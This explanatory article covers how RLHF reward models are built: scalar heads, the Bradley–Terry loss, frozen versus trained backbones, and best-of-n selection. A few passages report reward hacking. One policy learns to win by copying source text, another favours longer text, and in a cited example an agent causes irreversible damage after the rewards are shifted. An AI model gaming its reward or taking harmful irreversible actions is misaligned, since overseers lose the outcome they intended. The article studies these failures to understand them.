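# Reward models with a scalar head on a frozen language model, and selecting outputs by their scores

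## Background: language models, hidden states and human comparisons

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, an estimate of how much people would like that response. Chatbot developers use this number in two ways. They can train a language model to write responses that score higher, or they can leave the language model unchanged, generate several responses to the same prompt and keep the one with the highest score. The training method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as a method for problems whose goal is hard to specify. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, but people can usually recognize one.

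A reward model is usually a language model in which the layer that predicts words has been replaced with a much smaller layer, the scalar head, which produces a score. Everything below the head is called the backbone. Builders normally train the backbone and head together on human judgments. A variant that takes less compute trains only the head and leaves the backbone unchanged, or "frozen." Most reward models in use are not frozen, and a result about one kind may not hold for the other.

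### From text to hidden states

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. Tokens are words or pieces of words (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). English tokens mostly match whole words, but other languages tend to be split into more tokens per word. For example, Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of a paper by Einstein.

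Take the version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, worked with. It has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a stack of 36 layers and 774 million parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts. For each token in the input, the model looks up a list of 1,280 numbers in a table. This list is the token's first hidden state. Each layer then computes an update and adds it to the list, so that the hidden state after layer ℓ is

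h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention update + feed-forward update.

The attention update mixes in information from other tokens. The feed-forward update works on each token's list separately. A token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. So only the last token's hidden state can reflect the entire text, which is why the default scalar head, as Lambert describes it, takes that hidden state as its input.

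In an ordinary language model the last hidden state goes to the output layer instead. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write this step as

p(next token) = softmax(W · LN(h)),

where h is the hidden state after the final layer, LN is a rescaling step and W is a big table of weights with one row per token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a row by the hidden state gives that token a score. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing by the total. (Some models reuse the table of input lists as W and others learn a separate one, as *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) notes.)

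For this GPT-2, W has 50,257 rows of 1,280 weights, about 64 million in all. A simple scalar head has one row, like an output layer for a one-token vocabulary, but it outputs the raw score without a softmax.

Nobody can directly read what the 1,280 numbers hold, but there are ways to probe them. Lombardo and colleagues studied eight open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each layer, they trained a correction that translates its hidden states into a form the output layer can use. With the correction, the token that the model would eventually favor already ranked first at about 20 percent of positions in the earliest layers, whereas without it the output layer could extract almost nothing until near the end. The updates wrote that token into a form that lines up with W only in roughly the last fifth of the layers.

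Lombardo and colleagues' result gives a reason for some caution about freezing the language model, although they were not studying reward models. The final layers arrange the last hidden state for predicting the next token, and a head on a frozen model has to use that same state to predict whether people would like a response.

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

The output layer produces probabilities, and a program uses them to generate text by sampling. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the text so far is "So long and thanks for," and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until it picks a special token that marks the end of the response.

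With these odds, two runs choose the same first token only about a third of the time (0.44² + 0.33² + 0.15² + 0.08² ≈ 0.33). Once they differ, they tend to become less alike, because every later probability depends on the tokens already chosen. After a few hundred tokens, the two responses may contain different advice.

Developers can adjust the randomness by dividing the scores by a number called the temperature before the softmax. Ziegler and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 for some of their tasks. In the example above, that would raise "all" from 44 to 51 percent and cut "that" from 8 to about 4 percent. A program that always took the most likely token would give the same answer every time, leaving no alternatives to choose from.

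Choosing among responses is worthwhile because they vary. If each response to a prompt independently has a 25 percent chance of being good, four responses will include at least one good one 68 percent of the time (1 − 0.75⁴). Someone still has to identify the good response, and people are too slow and expensive to judge every set. A reward model can score the responses instead. The simplest way to use it is best-of-n, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

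### Why people compare answers instead of grading them

A reward model outputs a number, but Ziegler and colleagues trained theirs on people's comparisons of responses instead of numerical grades. In early experiments they asked for absolute numbers and found that people had trouble making fine distinctions consistently. On synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as numbers, so little was lost by switching. They showed labelers four responses at a time and asked for the best one, partly because reading the prompt takes effort and this spread that effort over four responses.

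Training on rankings has since become common practice, according to Lambert, and ratings are mostly used as extra information. Some teams ask labelers how strongly they prefer one response, on a scale of up to eight points, but usually discard the strength and keep only which response was preferred.

A human comparison is stored as a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, the response the labeler chose and the one they rejected. For example, if the prompt asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk, a labeler might choose "Six minutes in boiling water, then straight into cold water" over "That depends on many factors, and people around the world enjoy eggs in many different ways." The record doesn't include the labeler's reasons or how strongly they preferred the chosen response. A training rule called the Bradley–Terry loss is used to learn scores from many such records. It treats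 the first response's score minus the second's as the log-odds that people prefer the first.

A preference label records that one response was judged better than another, but the chosen response may still be incorrect. Jurafsky and Martin reprint a pair, adapted from a widely used dataset, in which the prompt asks whether ketchup counts as a smoothie. The chosen response claims that in the US all processed foods that come in a bottle are "smoothies," and the rejected response is just "Yes." The label would be the same if both responses had been excellent.

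The labels are also noisy. In the Ziegler paper, the researchers, who had written the labeling instructions, agreed with one another about 60 percent of the time when they labeled the same sets of four responses. Random guessing would give 25 percent. They agreed with their hired labelers 38 percent of the time on which text was most positive in tone, and 46 percent on which summary was best. Some of the disagreement comes from responses that barely differ, since all four came from the same model. But a reward model has only these labels to learn from, so where people disagree, its score can at best reflect that disagreement.

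### Policies, fine-tuning and KL divergence

The language model whose responses a reward model scores is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Here, a policy is a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. The policy and the reward model are separate models, even when both began as copies of the same pretrained model, as they did for Ziegler and colleagues.

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict tokens across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specific dataset. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model, which takes a lot of memory and computation when the model has billions of weights.

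LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, fine-tunes a model by training far fewer weights. It leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product the model adds to W. A layer that computed xW now computes xW + xAB. A matrix of 1,280 by 1,280 has about 1.6 million weights. If A is 1,280 by 8 and B is 8 by 1,280, they have 20,480 weights in total, a little over 1 percent as many. The added product changes the output of every adapted layer, and so changes the hidden states. A reward model trained with LoRA therefore doesn't have a frozen backbone in the sense that matters here, because training changes the hidden states its head receives.

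Both training and selection change which responses come out, and researchers need a measure of how much. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a new distribution P and an old one Q it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · ln(P(y) / Q(y)),

summed over all possible responses y. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

In the egg example, if the policy can give only those two answers, the divergence is easy to calculate. At first the policy gives each answer half the time. After some training, it gives the six-minute answer 80 percent of the time and the vague one 20 percent. The divergence is 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.376 − 0.183, or about 0.19 nats. It would be zero if the policy hadn't changed, and ln 2, about 0.69, if the policy always gave the six-minute answer. The divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions. Measured from the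 old one to the new, it is about 0.22 nats instead of 0.19.

Real policies choose among far more than two responses, and their KL divergences can be larger. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a policy with a KL divergence of 8 nats from the starting policy. At that divergence, the new policy's responses are about 3,000 times as likely under it as under the starting policy, averaged on a logarithmic scale. During training, the team subtracted a KL penalty from the reward, partly to keep the policy from moving to kinds of text where the reward model's scores no longer meant much.

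### Two meanings of "frozen"

Papers on reward models use "frozen" in two senses. A frozen *backbone* is a pretrained language model whose weights stay fixed while the scalar head is trained. A frozen *reward model* has finished training, and all its weights, including the head's, stay fixed while it scores a policy's responses.

Freezing the language model while training a reward model is a separate choice from freezing the finished reward model while training a policy. Ziegler and colleagues did not freeze the language model, but fine-tuned it to make their reward model. In what they called offline runs, they held the finished reward model fixed throughout policy training. In online runs, they kept collecting comparisons of the policy's newest responses and retrained the reward model 19 times as the policy trained.

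The benefit of the retraining depended on the task. For two tasks about the style of a short continuation, people liked the offline and online policies about equally. For one of the summarization tasks, they preferred the online policy 71 percent of the time, and the offline policy often wrote inaccurate summaries. A fixed scorer can become less reliable as the policy's outputs move away from the text the scorer was trained on, even if its backbone was trained thoroughly.

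Developers freeze the backbone mostly to save computation. On the GPT-2 model above, a one-row head has 1,280 weights to train (perhaps one more for a constant), against 774 million for the full model. Because the backbone never changes, a developer can also run each response through it once, store the last hidden state, and train as many heads as they like on the stored lists. This doesn't work with full fine-tuning, because every update to the backbone makes the stored lists obsolete. But full fine-tuning can change the hidden states. If the difference between the two egg answers is hard to find in the original 1,280 numbers, full fine-tuning can make it easier to find, while a head on a frozen backbone can only use the original numbers.

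## 2019–2020: a linear scoring head trained on human comparisons

Most reward models still follow a design that OpenAI researchers developed in 2019 and 2020. Ziegler and colleagues (2019) added a scoring head to GPT-2. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) did the same with larger models and more careful labeling in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Both teams trained the backbone along with the head. But a reward model with a frozen backbone usually has the same kind of head and loss, so its scores have the same limits.

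### From language model to scorer

To build the scorer, a developer removes a trained language model's output layer, runs the prompt and the response through the backbone as one text, and multiplies the final hidden state at the last token by a single weight vector:

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b.

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, h is the hidden state and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying each number in h by the matching weight in w and adding the results.

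The weights in w start out random, so the first scores are meaningless. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced Stiennon's work with open models and checked the original code. They found that the starting weights had a standard deviation of 1/√(d + 1), where d is the length of the hidden state, and that the formula in Stiennon's paper had left out the square root. This scaling keeps the first scores modest even when the hidden state is long. Stiennon and colleagues trained 3 to 10 copies of each reward model with different random seeds and kept the best, because the head's starting weights and the order of the data both affected the results.

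Programs process texts in batches and fill up the shorter ones with meaningless padding tokens. The score has to come from the last real token, which in Huang's setup is a marker for the end of the text. Reading the wrong position gives a very different number. In one of Huang's examples, a summary ends with "leave me alone?" and the head gives −3.93 at "me," −1.83 at "alone," 0.24 at the question mark and 0.65, the actual score, at the end marker. The training loss never uses the outputs at earlier tokens, so nothing makes them meaningful, and Huang and colleagues found that they were almost always negative.

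### The Bradley–Terry loss

The loss comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Their model gives each item a positive strength p, and the probability that item i beats item j is pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). If the strength is *e* raised to the power of a score r, this becomes

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ)) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ),

where σ, the sigmoid function, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

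In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this model to train neural networks on people's choices between two short video clips of an Atari game or a simulated robot. They compared the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

For a preference pair with a chosen response c and a rejected response r, the loss is

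L = −ln σ(r_c − r_r).

Suppose the reward model gives the six-minute egg answer a score of 1.2 and the vague answer 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a labeler prefers the six-minute answer is σ(0.8) ≈ 0.69. If the labeler did prefer it, the loss is −ln 0.69 ≈ 0.37. The gradient determines how strongly training pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down, and its magnitude is 1 − 0.69 = 0.31 for both.

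| Chosen score minus rejected score | Predicted probability of the label | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.31 | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The first row shows the case where the labeler prefers the vague answer instead. The loss is three times as high, and the correction is more than twice as strong. In the last row, the model already scores the preferred answer much higher than the other, so it learns almost nothing from the pair.

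For the head, the correction is 0.31 times the difference between the two hidden states, h_c − h_r. It raises the weights in w on components that are larger in the chosen response's hidden state and lowers them on components that are smaller. Full fine-tuning also updates the backbone. With a frozen backbone, training reduces to logistic regression on the differences between hidden states. Statisticians had combined the Bradley–Terry model with a linear score of this kind by 1973, according to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024).

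Chess players play many games from which their ratings can be estimated, and language models on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, also appear in many comparisons. Sun and colleagues cite a count of 130 models and 1.7 million comparisons there. But in a typical preference dataset each response appears in just one pair, which is too little data to estimate a separate rating for each response. The reward model instead uses one scoring function for all responses, including the egg answer. It learns which features of hidden states go with being chosen, and uses them to score responses that no one has compared.

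Wrong labels cause another difficulty. If the model favors one response by 5 points and a labeler mistakenly picks the other, the gradient weight is 0.993, close to the maximum. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, however obvious the choice, which reduces the weight for the same mistake to about 0.11. The losses that Ziegler and Stiennon later published don't include this correction.

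### Why a score has no absolute meaning

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores. If the egg answers had scored 101.2 and 100.4, the difference would still be 0.8 and training would not change. The constant b cancels out, so the loss does not determine its value. Statisticians usually add a constraint to fix it. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), for example, makes all the scores sum to zero.

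One constraint isn't enough for reward models, because both responses in a pair normally answer the same prompt, so any part of the score that depends only on the prompt also cancels out. Suppose the model gives 1.2 and 0.4 to the egg answers, and 5.0 and 4.5 to two answers about tax law. The worse tax answer scores 3.3 points higher than the better egg answer, but no labeler compared the two. Some of that gap may come from the random initialization. If certain numbers in the hidden state reflect the topic and are the same for both responses in every pair, the weights on those numbers get no gradient from the loss and stay near their starting values.

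This doesn't affect best-of-n, which only compares responses to the same prompt, but it's a serious problem for threshold rejection. A rule that discards everything below 1.5 would reject both egg answers and keep both tax answers, possibly just because of their topics. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) similarly notes that a single score has no probabilistic meaning of its own, and recommends an extra calibration step for uses such as safety filters. Preference pairs within prompts can't provide that calibration, which requires other data, such as labels that mark individual responses as acceptable or not.

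Developers pick a zero point after training. Christiano and colleagues shifted and scaled the scores to a mean of zero and a constant spread, because "the position of the rewards is underdetermined by our learning problem." Ziegler and colleagues normalized theirs to mean 0 and variance 1 on responses from the original language model. Stiennon and colleagues set the average score of the human-written summaries in their dataset to 0, so a positive score means roughly "better than a typical human summary." Each choice sets one constant for the whole dataset and leaves the differences between prompts as they were.

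The constant that comparisons leave undetermined can still matter. Ziegler and colleagues gave a fixed reward of −1 to any continuation that lacked a period in the right place. After normalization, −1 meant one standard deviation below average. On the raw scores, it might have been far below average or even above it. *Parenting* (2019) gives a more worrying example, for agents that act over many steps. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change people's preferences between recordings of equal length, but it can change which behavior earns the most reward. In the example, the agent causes irreversible damage that the person didn't want.

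People could also compare responses to different prompts, which would make scores comparable across prompts. Sun and colleagues find nothing in the theory that rules this out. They favor it because responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, and labelers make fewer mistakes when the difference is large. In their worked example, labelers get 67.5 percent of pairs right at one level of variation in quality and 77.8 percent when the variance is four times as high. But it's hard to see how a labeler should decide whether an answer about eggs is better than one about taxes, and the calculation assumes that the quality of both lies on one scale.

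### GPT-2 with a scoring head

Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers to pick the best of four responses, so they needed a version of the loss for four scores:

L = −ln( e^(r_b) / (e^(r₀) + e^(r₁) + e^(r₂) + e^(r₃)) ),

where r_b is the score of the response the labeler picked. If all four scores are equal, the predicted probability is 25 percent and the loss is ln 4, or about 1.39. With two responses instead of four, the formula is exactly the Bradley–Terry loss.

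The 1-to-10 ratings the team tried first could in principle have supplied the zero point that comparisons lack, but the labelers didn't have a stable one. Two good labelers often used the scale differently, and their ratings drifted during training as they got used to the policy's newer responses.

The team trained the reward model, GPT-2 with a random linear head, for only one pass through the data, because more passes risked overfitting, where a model memorizes its training examples instead of learning something general. Whenever they retrained the reward model on new labels, they started again from the original language model with a new random head, rather than from the current policy, even though the policy had by then been trained far more on the task.

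The team had tried to use a single network with one head for writing and another for scoring. This would have saved computation, because both heads could use the same hidden states. The team also hoped that the scorer would improve along with the policy and become harder to exploit. Several attempts failed. The scorer had at most 60,000 labeled examples, while the policy trained on 2 million episodes, each a prompt and a response. Keeping the scorer accurate while the policy changed the shared weights took many passes through the same labels, which led to overfitting. A reward model with a frozen backbone can safely share hidden states with a language model, as long as that language model is frozen too.

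The reward model needed little data for simple questions of style. When the goal was positive sentiment, labelers preferred continuations from a policy trained using 5,000 comparisons over those from the original model 88 percent of the time. For vivid description, the figure was 86 percent. Using 20,000 comparisons made no clear difference.

With 60,000 labels, the summarization policy produced summaries of Reddit posts that labelers preferred to human-written ones 96 percent of the time. But it mostly copied, lifting whole sentences from the source 71 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 percent for news articles. Copying keeps a summary accurate, and the instructions penalized inaccuracy without mentioning copying. The researchers also suspected that some labelers checked for copied text because it was quick. They couldn't show that the reward model had learned anything beyond rewarding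 copying. It was trained on the labelers' choices, which didn't quite match what the researchers wanted.

The reward model had learned what labelers disliked. A coding error once flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty while the team was asleep. The instructions had told labelers to rate sexually explicit text very low, so by morning the policy was writing only sexually explicit text, in fluent English, whatever the prompt.

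### Better labels and bigger models

To improve the labeling, Stiennon and colleagues trained the labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and regularly compared their choices with the researchers' own. On one set of summary pairs, labelers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time (±2), and researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time (±4). Random guessing would give 50 percent on pairs, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those from Ziegler's four-way choices. When the researchers discussed a comparison first, they agreed about 95 percent of the time, which suggests that much of the disagreement came more from hasty reading than from different tastes.

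"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" (2020) placed the head on a model already fine-tuned to write summaries of Reddit posts, and trained it with the pairwise loss, again for one epoch. The dataset had about 65,000 comparisons. To measure the effects of data and model size, the paper trained seven reward models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of the model's size raised it by about 1.8, so at those rates doubling the model's size improves accuracy about as much as tripling the data.

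The reward model's accuracy is limited because it is measured against one person's choice. Labelers agreed with each other 72 percent of the time on the training data. If each labeler sides with the majority view with probability p, two labelers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.72 when p is about 0.83. So even a perfect predictor of the majority view would match individual labels only about 83 percent of the time. Taking the majority of three labels raised labelers' agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent, but the team usually spent its money on more pairs instead. Discarding low-confidence labels didn't help, because they were still useful, though less so than confident ones.

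On summaries of news articles, which weren't in the training data, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with labelers 66.5 percent of the time, almost as often as labelers agreed with each other (66.9 percent). When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that it said the wrong person did something, the model scored the correct version higher 97.2 percent of the time. When labelers made small improvements to a summary, the model scored the improved version higher 82.8 percent of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1 percent of the time.

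The reward model is biased toward longer summaries. When the improved version of a summary was shorter, the model scored it higher only 62.6 percent of the time, while people preferred it 76.4 percent of the time. The overall figure in that last result is close to the human one because the bias doesn't hurt the model's accuracy on edits that add text. A policy or selection rule that relies on this score will tend to favor longer text, even when it is no better. The paper also reports that optimizing harder against the score eventually made the summaries worse.

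In their reproduction, Huang and colleagues also found that larger reward models were more accurate on held-out comparisons. They used Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The held-out comparisons are a fairly demanding test because they cover 241 different pairings of the systems that wrote the summaries, compared with 47 in the training data.

### The same recipe in 2025 and 2026

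This design has changed very little. Lambert still gives it as the default in the November 2026 edition of his book, with one epoch as the most common training length. The loss takes one line of code. In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) followed the same steps to build a reward model for culturally appropriate behavior. They put a linear head on the last non-padding token of two Qwen3 models (0.6 and 4 billion parameters) and trained all the weights with the Bradley–Terry loss.

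Yuan and colleagues changed the labels. They had an AI evaluator score responses from 1 to 5, turned the scores into preference pairs and dropped the ties. Matching the data to the task mattered more than model size. They tested reward models by having each pick the best of 16 responses on CultureForest, a benchmark of social situations in different cultures. Their 4-billion-parameter model reached 60.2, compared with 56.9 for picking at random. Seven general-purpose reward models, including one with 70 billion parameters, all did worse than random. Because the reward scores had no fixed zero point, Yuan and colleagues subtracted the median, divided by a measure of spread and squeezed the result into the range from 0 to 1 before using the scores to train a policy.

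### Does one ranking fit everyone?

The main objection to the Bradley–Terry loss is that a single score puts all the responses to a prompt in one order. If A scores higher than B and B higher than C, then A must score higher than C. People's preferences don't always follow this rule, and a group's preferences can break it even when each member is consistent. Suppose one labeler ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three labelers prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. With equal numbers of each comparison, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when all three responses get the same score, which predicts 50 percent every time.

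A related complaint is that a single score mixes different qualities. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a label doesn't show which quality decided the comparison, so the model may learn a surface feature that correlates with being chosen. The length bias in Stiennon's model could be an example. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists common remedies, including a length penalty during training and separate heads for helpfulness, safety and accuracy. It also lists the model's inability to represent ties as a flaw, but this seems less serious, since Christiano and colleagues let people call two clips equally good and counted that label as half a vote for each.

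Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, developed an alternative that drops the single ranking. Their general preference model replaces the scalar head with one that outputs a short list of numbers for each response. In the simplest case there are two numbers per response. If response i gets (a, b) and response j gets (c, d), the log-odds that people prefer i are

s(i over j) = ad − bc.

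Swapping the responses flips the sign. If the second number is always 1, the formula becomes a − c, the Bradley–Terry difference between two scores. But if the lists are three points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, each response beats the next with a probability of about 70 percent, and the last beats the first with the same probability. The backbone still processes each response only once. Models that process two responses together can also represent cycles, but they need a separate run for every pair.

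On four datasets that the authors built to contain cycles, their model got 100 percent of comparisons right and the Bradley–Terry model got between 50 and 63 percent. They describe the Bradley–Terry result as close to random guessing, which is a little harsh, since any ranking of three items in a cycle gets at least one of the three comparisons wrong and so can't get more than 67 percent right. The results show that the new model can represent cycles, but not how common cycles are in ordinary preference data.

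On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the gain was 7.4 points with a 2-billion-parameter backbone (74.9 to 82.3 percent) but only 1.3 points with an 8-billion-parameter one (90.6 to 91.9). Both gains use the best of four sizes for the list of numbers. An AI judge preferred responses from policies trained with the general preference model more often than those from policies trained with the Bradley–Terry model, but the preferred policies also wrote longer responses. Correcting for length reversed the order, and by the third round of training the Bradley–Terry policies were ahead in all four comparisons, by 1.4 to 4.5 points. The evidence that the extra flexibility helps in practice is therefore weak, at least with larger backbones.

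Sun and colleagues defend the single score differently, by giving conditions under which the Bradley–Terry model is right. They assume that each response has one true quality, and that each labeler sees that quality plus a personal bias. If the difference between a labeler's biases toward two responses follows a logistic distribution, which is a particular bell-shaped curve, then the share of labelers who prefer one response matches the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. With enough comparisons, and some conditions on how smoothly quality varies, the learned scores then approach the true ones up to a constant. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also derives Bradley–Terry as a special case of a broader model. These derivations make the assumptions clear, but they don't answer the objection, because the three labelers who produce a cycle don't fit a model with one true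 quality and independent random biases.

Sun and colleagues' stronger argument is that selection doesn't need the probabilities to be right. Best-of-n picks the same response whether it uses the scores, their cubes or any other transformation that keeps them in order. So a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, and the Bradley–Terry loss is one of several ways to train it to do that. They propose a simpler one, which ignores the pairing and trains an ordinary classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. The score is the classifier's output before it is converted to a probability.

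This argument applies only where a correct ranking exists, so a single score still can't represent true cycles in preferences. But best-of-n has to return one response even when preferences are cyclic. Zhang and colleagues' training method also needs one number per response, which they get by averaging the response's log-odds of being preferred to each of the others sampled for the same prompt. In a perfectly even cycle these averages are all zero, so the general preference model has no more basis for choosing a winner than Bradley–Terry does.

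## 2022–2026: training the head alone and what it costs in accuracy

A reward model that only has to put responses in the right order may not need billions of trainable weights. Language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters often have hidden states of 4,096 numbers. Freezing such a model and training only a linear head on it leaves 4,096 weights to train.

Freezing the backbone saves computation and protects what it learned in pretraining, which narrow training can damage. But on text like their training data, reward models with a frozen backbone have usually been less accurate than those whose backbone was also trained. In one set of experiments, the gap grew with the number of preference pairs.

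### Training only the head

A developer with a frozen backbone and a set of preference pairs can train a linear head in five steps:

1. Join each prompt to its chosen response, and separately to its rejected one, and run both texts through the backbone.
2. Store the hidden state at the last real token of each text. Call these h_c and h_r.
3. Subtract one from the other to get d = h_c − h_r for each pair.
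4. Find the weights w that minimize the average of −ln σ(w · d) over all pairs, plus a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖². Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ is a small positive number that the developer picks by checking accuracy on held-out pairs.
5. To score a new response, run it through the same backbone and compute w · h.

Only running the backbone requires powerful hardware. At two bytes per number, a hidden state of 4,096 numbers takes up about 8 kilobytes. Storing one difference between hidden states for each of 400,000 pairs therefore takes about 3.3 gigabytes, which fits in a laptop's memory.

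Step 4 is a convex problem. Along any direction u of length 1, the loss for one pair has curvature σ(1 − σ)(d · u)², which is never negative, and the penalty adds λ. The total loss therefore has exactly one minimum, and a sound optimizer will reach it from any starting weights. Copies of this head trained from different starting weights would all come out the same, unlike Stiennon and colleagues' reward models.

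The penalty also keeps the weights from growing without limit. If some w ranks every training pair correctly, doubling it lowers the loss further, and with fewer than 4,096 pairs such a w almost always exists, even if the labels are random. Some weights get no gradient from the ranking loss because the numbers they multiply are the same for both responses in every pair. The penalty shrinks these weights to zero. Scores for egg answers and tax answers still aren't comparable, but the gap between them no longer depends on the weights' random starting values.

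### Between frozen and fully trained

Developers can also train more than a linear head and less than the whole model. These are approximate figures for a backbone with 8 billion parameters and a hidden size of 4,096:

| What trains | Weights trained | Are stored hidden states reusable? | Single solution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head | 4,096 | Yes | Yes, with a penalty |
| Nonlinear head with 1,024 inner units | 4.2 million | Yes | No |
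| LoRA matrices and a head | Millions | No | No |
| Upper half of the layers and a head | 4 billion | Only up to the last frozen layer | No |
| Everything | 8 billion | No | No |

A typical nonlinear head multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, sets the negative results to zero, and combines the rest into a score. This lets it score the same trait in a response differently depending on the prompt. Suppose one number in the hidden state represents whether the prompt has a simple factual answer, and another represents how much the response hedges. A linear head has to give hedging the same weight for every prompt, unless the backbone has already combined the two numbers. A nonlinear head can penalize hedging in answers to a simple question about boiled eggs and reward it in answers about a worrying symptom.

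If only the lower layers are frozen, storing their output for a 500-token text takes about 4 megabytes, compared with 8 kilobytes when only the head is trained. The difference arises because the upper layers' attention uses the hidden state of every token.

### How a random head distorts the backbone

In full fine-tuning, the gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss changes the backbone from the first update, pushing the chosen response's hidden state in the direction of the scalar head's weight vector w and the rejected one's in the opposite direction. Since w starts out random, the early updates adjust the backbone to fit an arbitrary direction.

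*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) analyzes fine-tuning in a simplified network, where a linear backbone B turns an input x into features Bx and a linear head v turns those features into a prediction. Fine-tuning changes B only in the directions that the training inputs span, so an input at right angles to all of them keeps its original features. The head, however, adapts to the changed features of the training inputs, so it predicts poorly from the unchanged features of the unfamiliar input.

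As the pretrained features approach perfection, the error of head-only training on unfamiliar inputs provably becomes negligible compared with that of fine-tuning. This holds at every point in fine-tuning, so stopping early doesn't help. On familiar inputs, fine-tuning does better if the pretrained features have any flaws, because it can correct flaws that training the head alone can't.

Kumar and colleagues' experiments with image classifiers mostly followed this pattern. On images like the training data, full fine-tuning averaged 85.1 percent accuracy and head-only training 82.9 percent. On ten test sets of unfamiliar images, fine-tuning averaged 59.3 percent and head-only training 66.2 percent. The gap was largest for classifiers trained on sketches and tested on photos, clip art and paintings, where fine-tuning reached 55.5 percent and head-only training 79.7 percent. Fine-tuning did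 better on the two test sets that closely resembled their training data, and could also do better on unfamiliar images when the pretrained features were poorer.

The evidence for the mechanism itself is less clear. On one dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction, but it's small compared with the theory's simplified case, where some features don't move at all.

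Their remedy was to train the head alone first, then unfreeze the backbone and train everything, so that the head was no longer random when the backbone started to change. This gave the best average accuracy on both kinds of images (85.7 and 68.9 percent), and the features moved about a twentieth as far as in full fine-tuning. For a reward model, the first stage would be the five steps above, which add little compute to full fine-tuning.

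### What freezing costs a reward model

In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) checked whether the same trade-off appears in reward models. They trained reward models built on a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, using pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference data. They tested the models on held-out pairs from the same collection and on two out-of-distribution sets: HHH-Alignment, which tests judgments of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench, which contains human preferences between chatbot answers. The table gives the percentage of pairs each model ranked correctly. The third model in each group uses the remedy described below.

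| Training pairs | Model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Trained | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | Trained, with text loss | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Trained | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | Trained, with text loss | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
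| 400,000 | Trained | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | Trained, with text loss | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

With 8,000 pairs, the frozen model scored 3.7 points higher on HHH-Alignment and tied on MT-Bench. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a sign of feature distortion. But HHH-Alignment has only about 220 comparisons, so the lead amounts to roughly eight of them and is weak evidence of an advantage.

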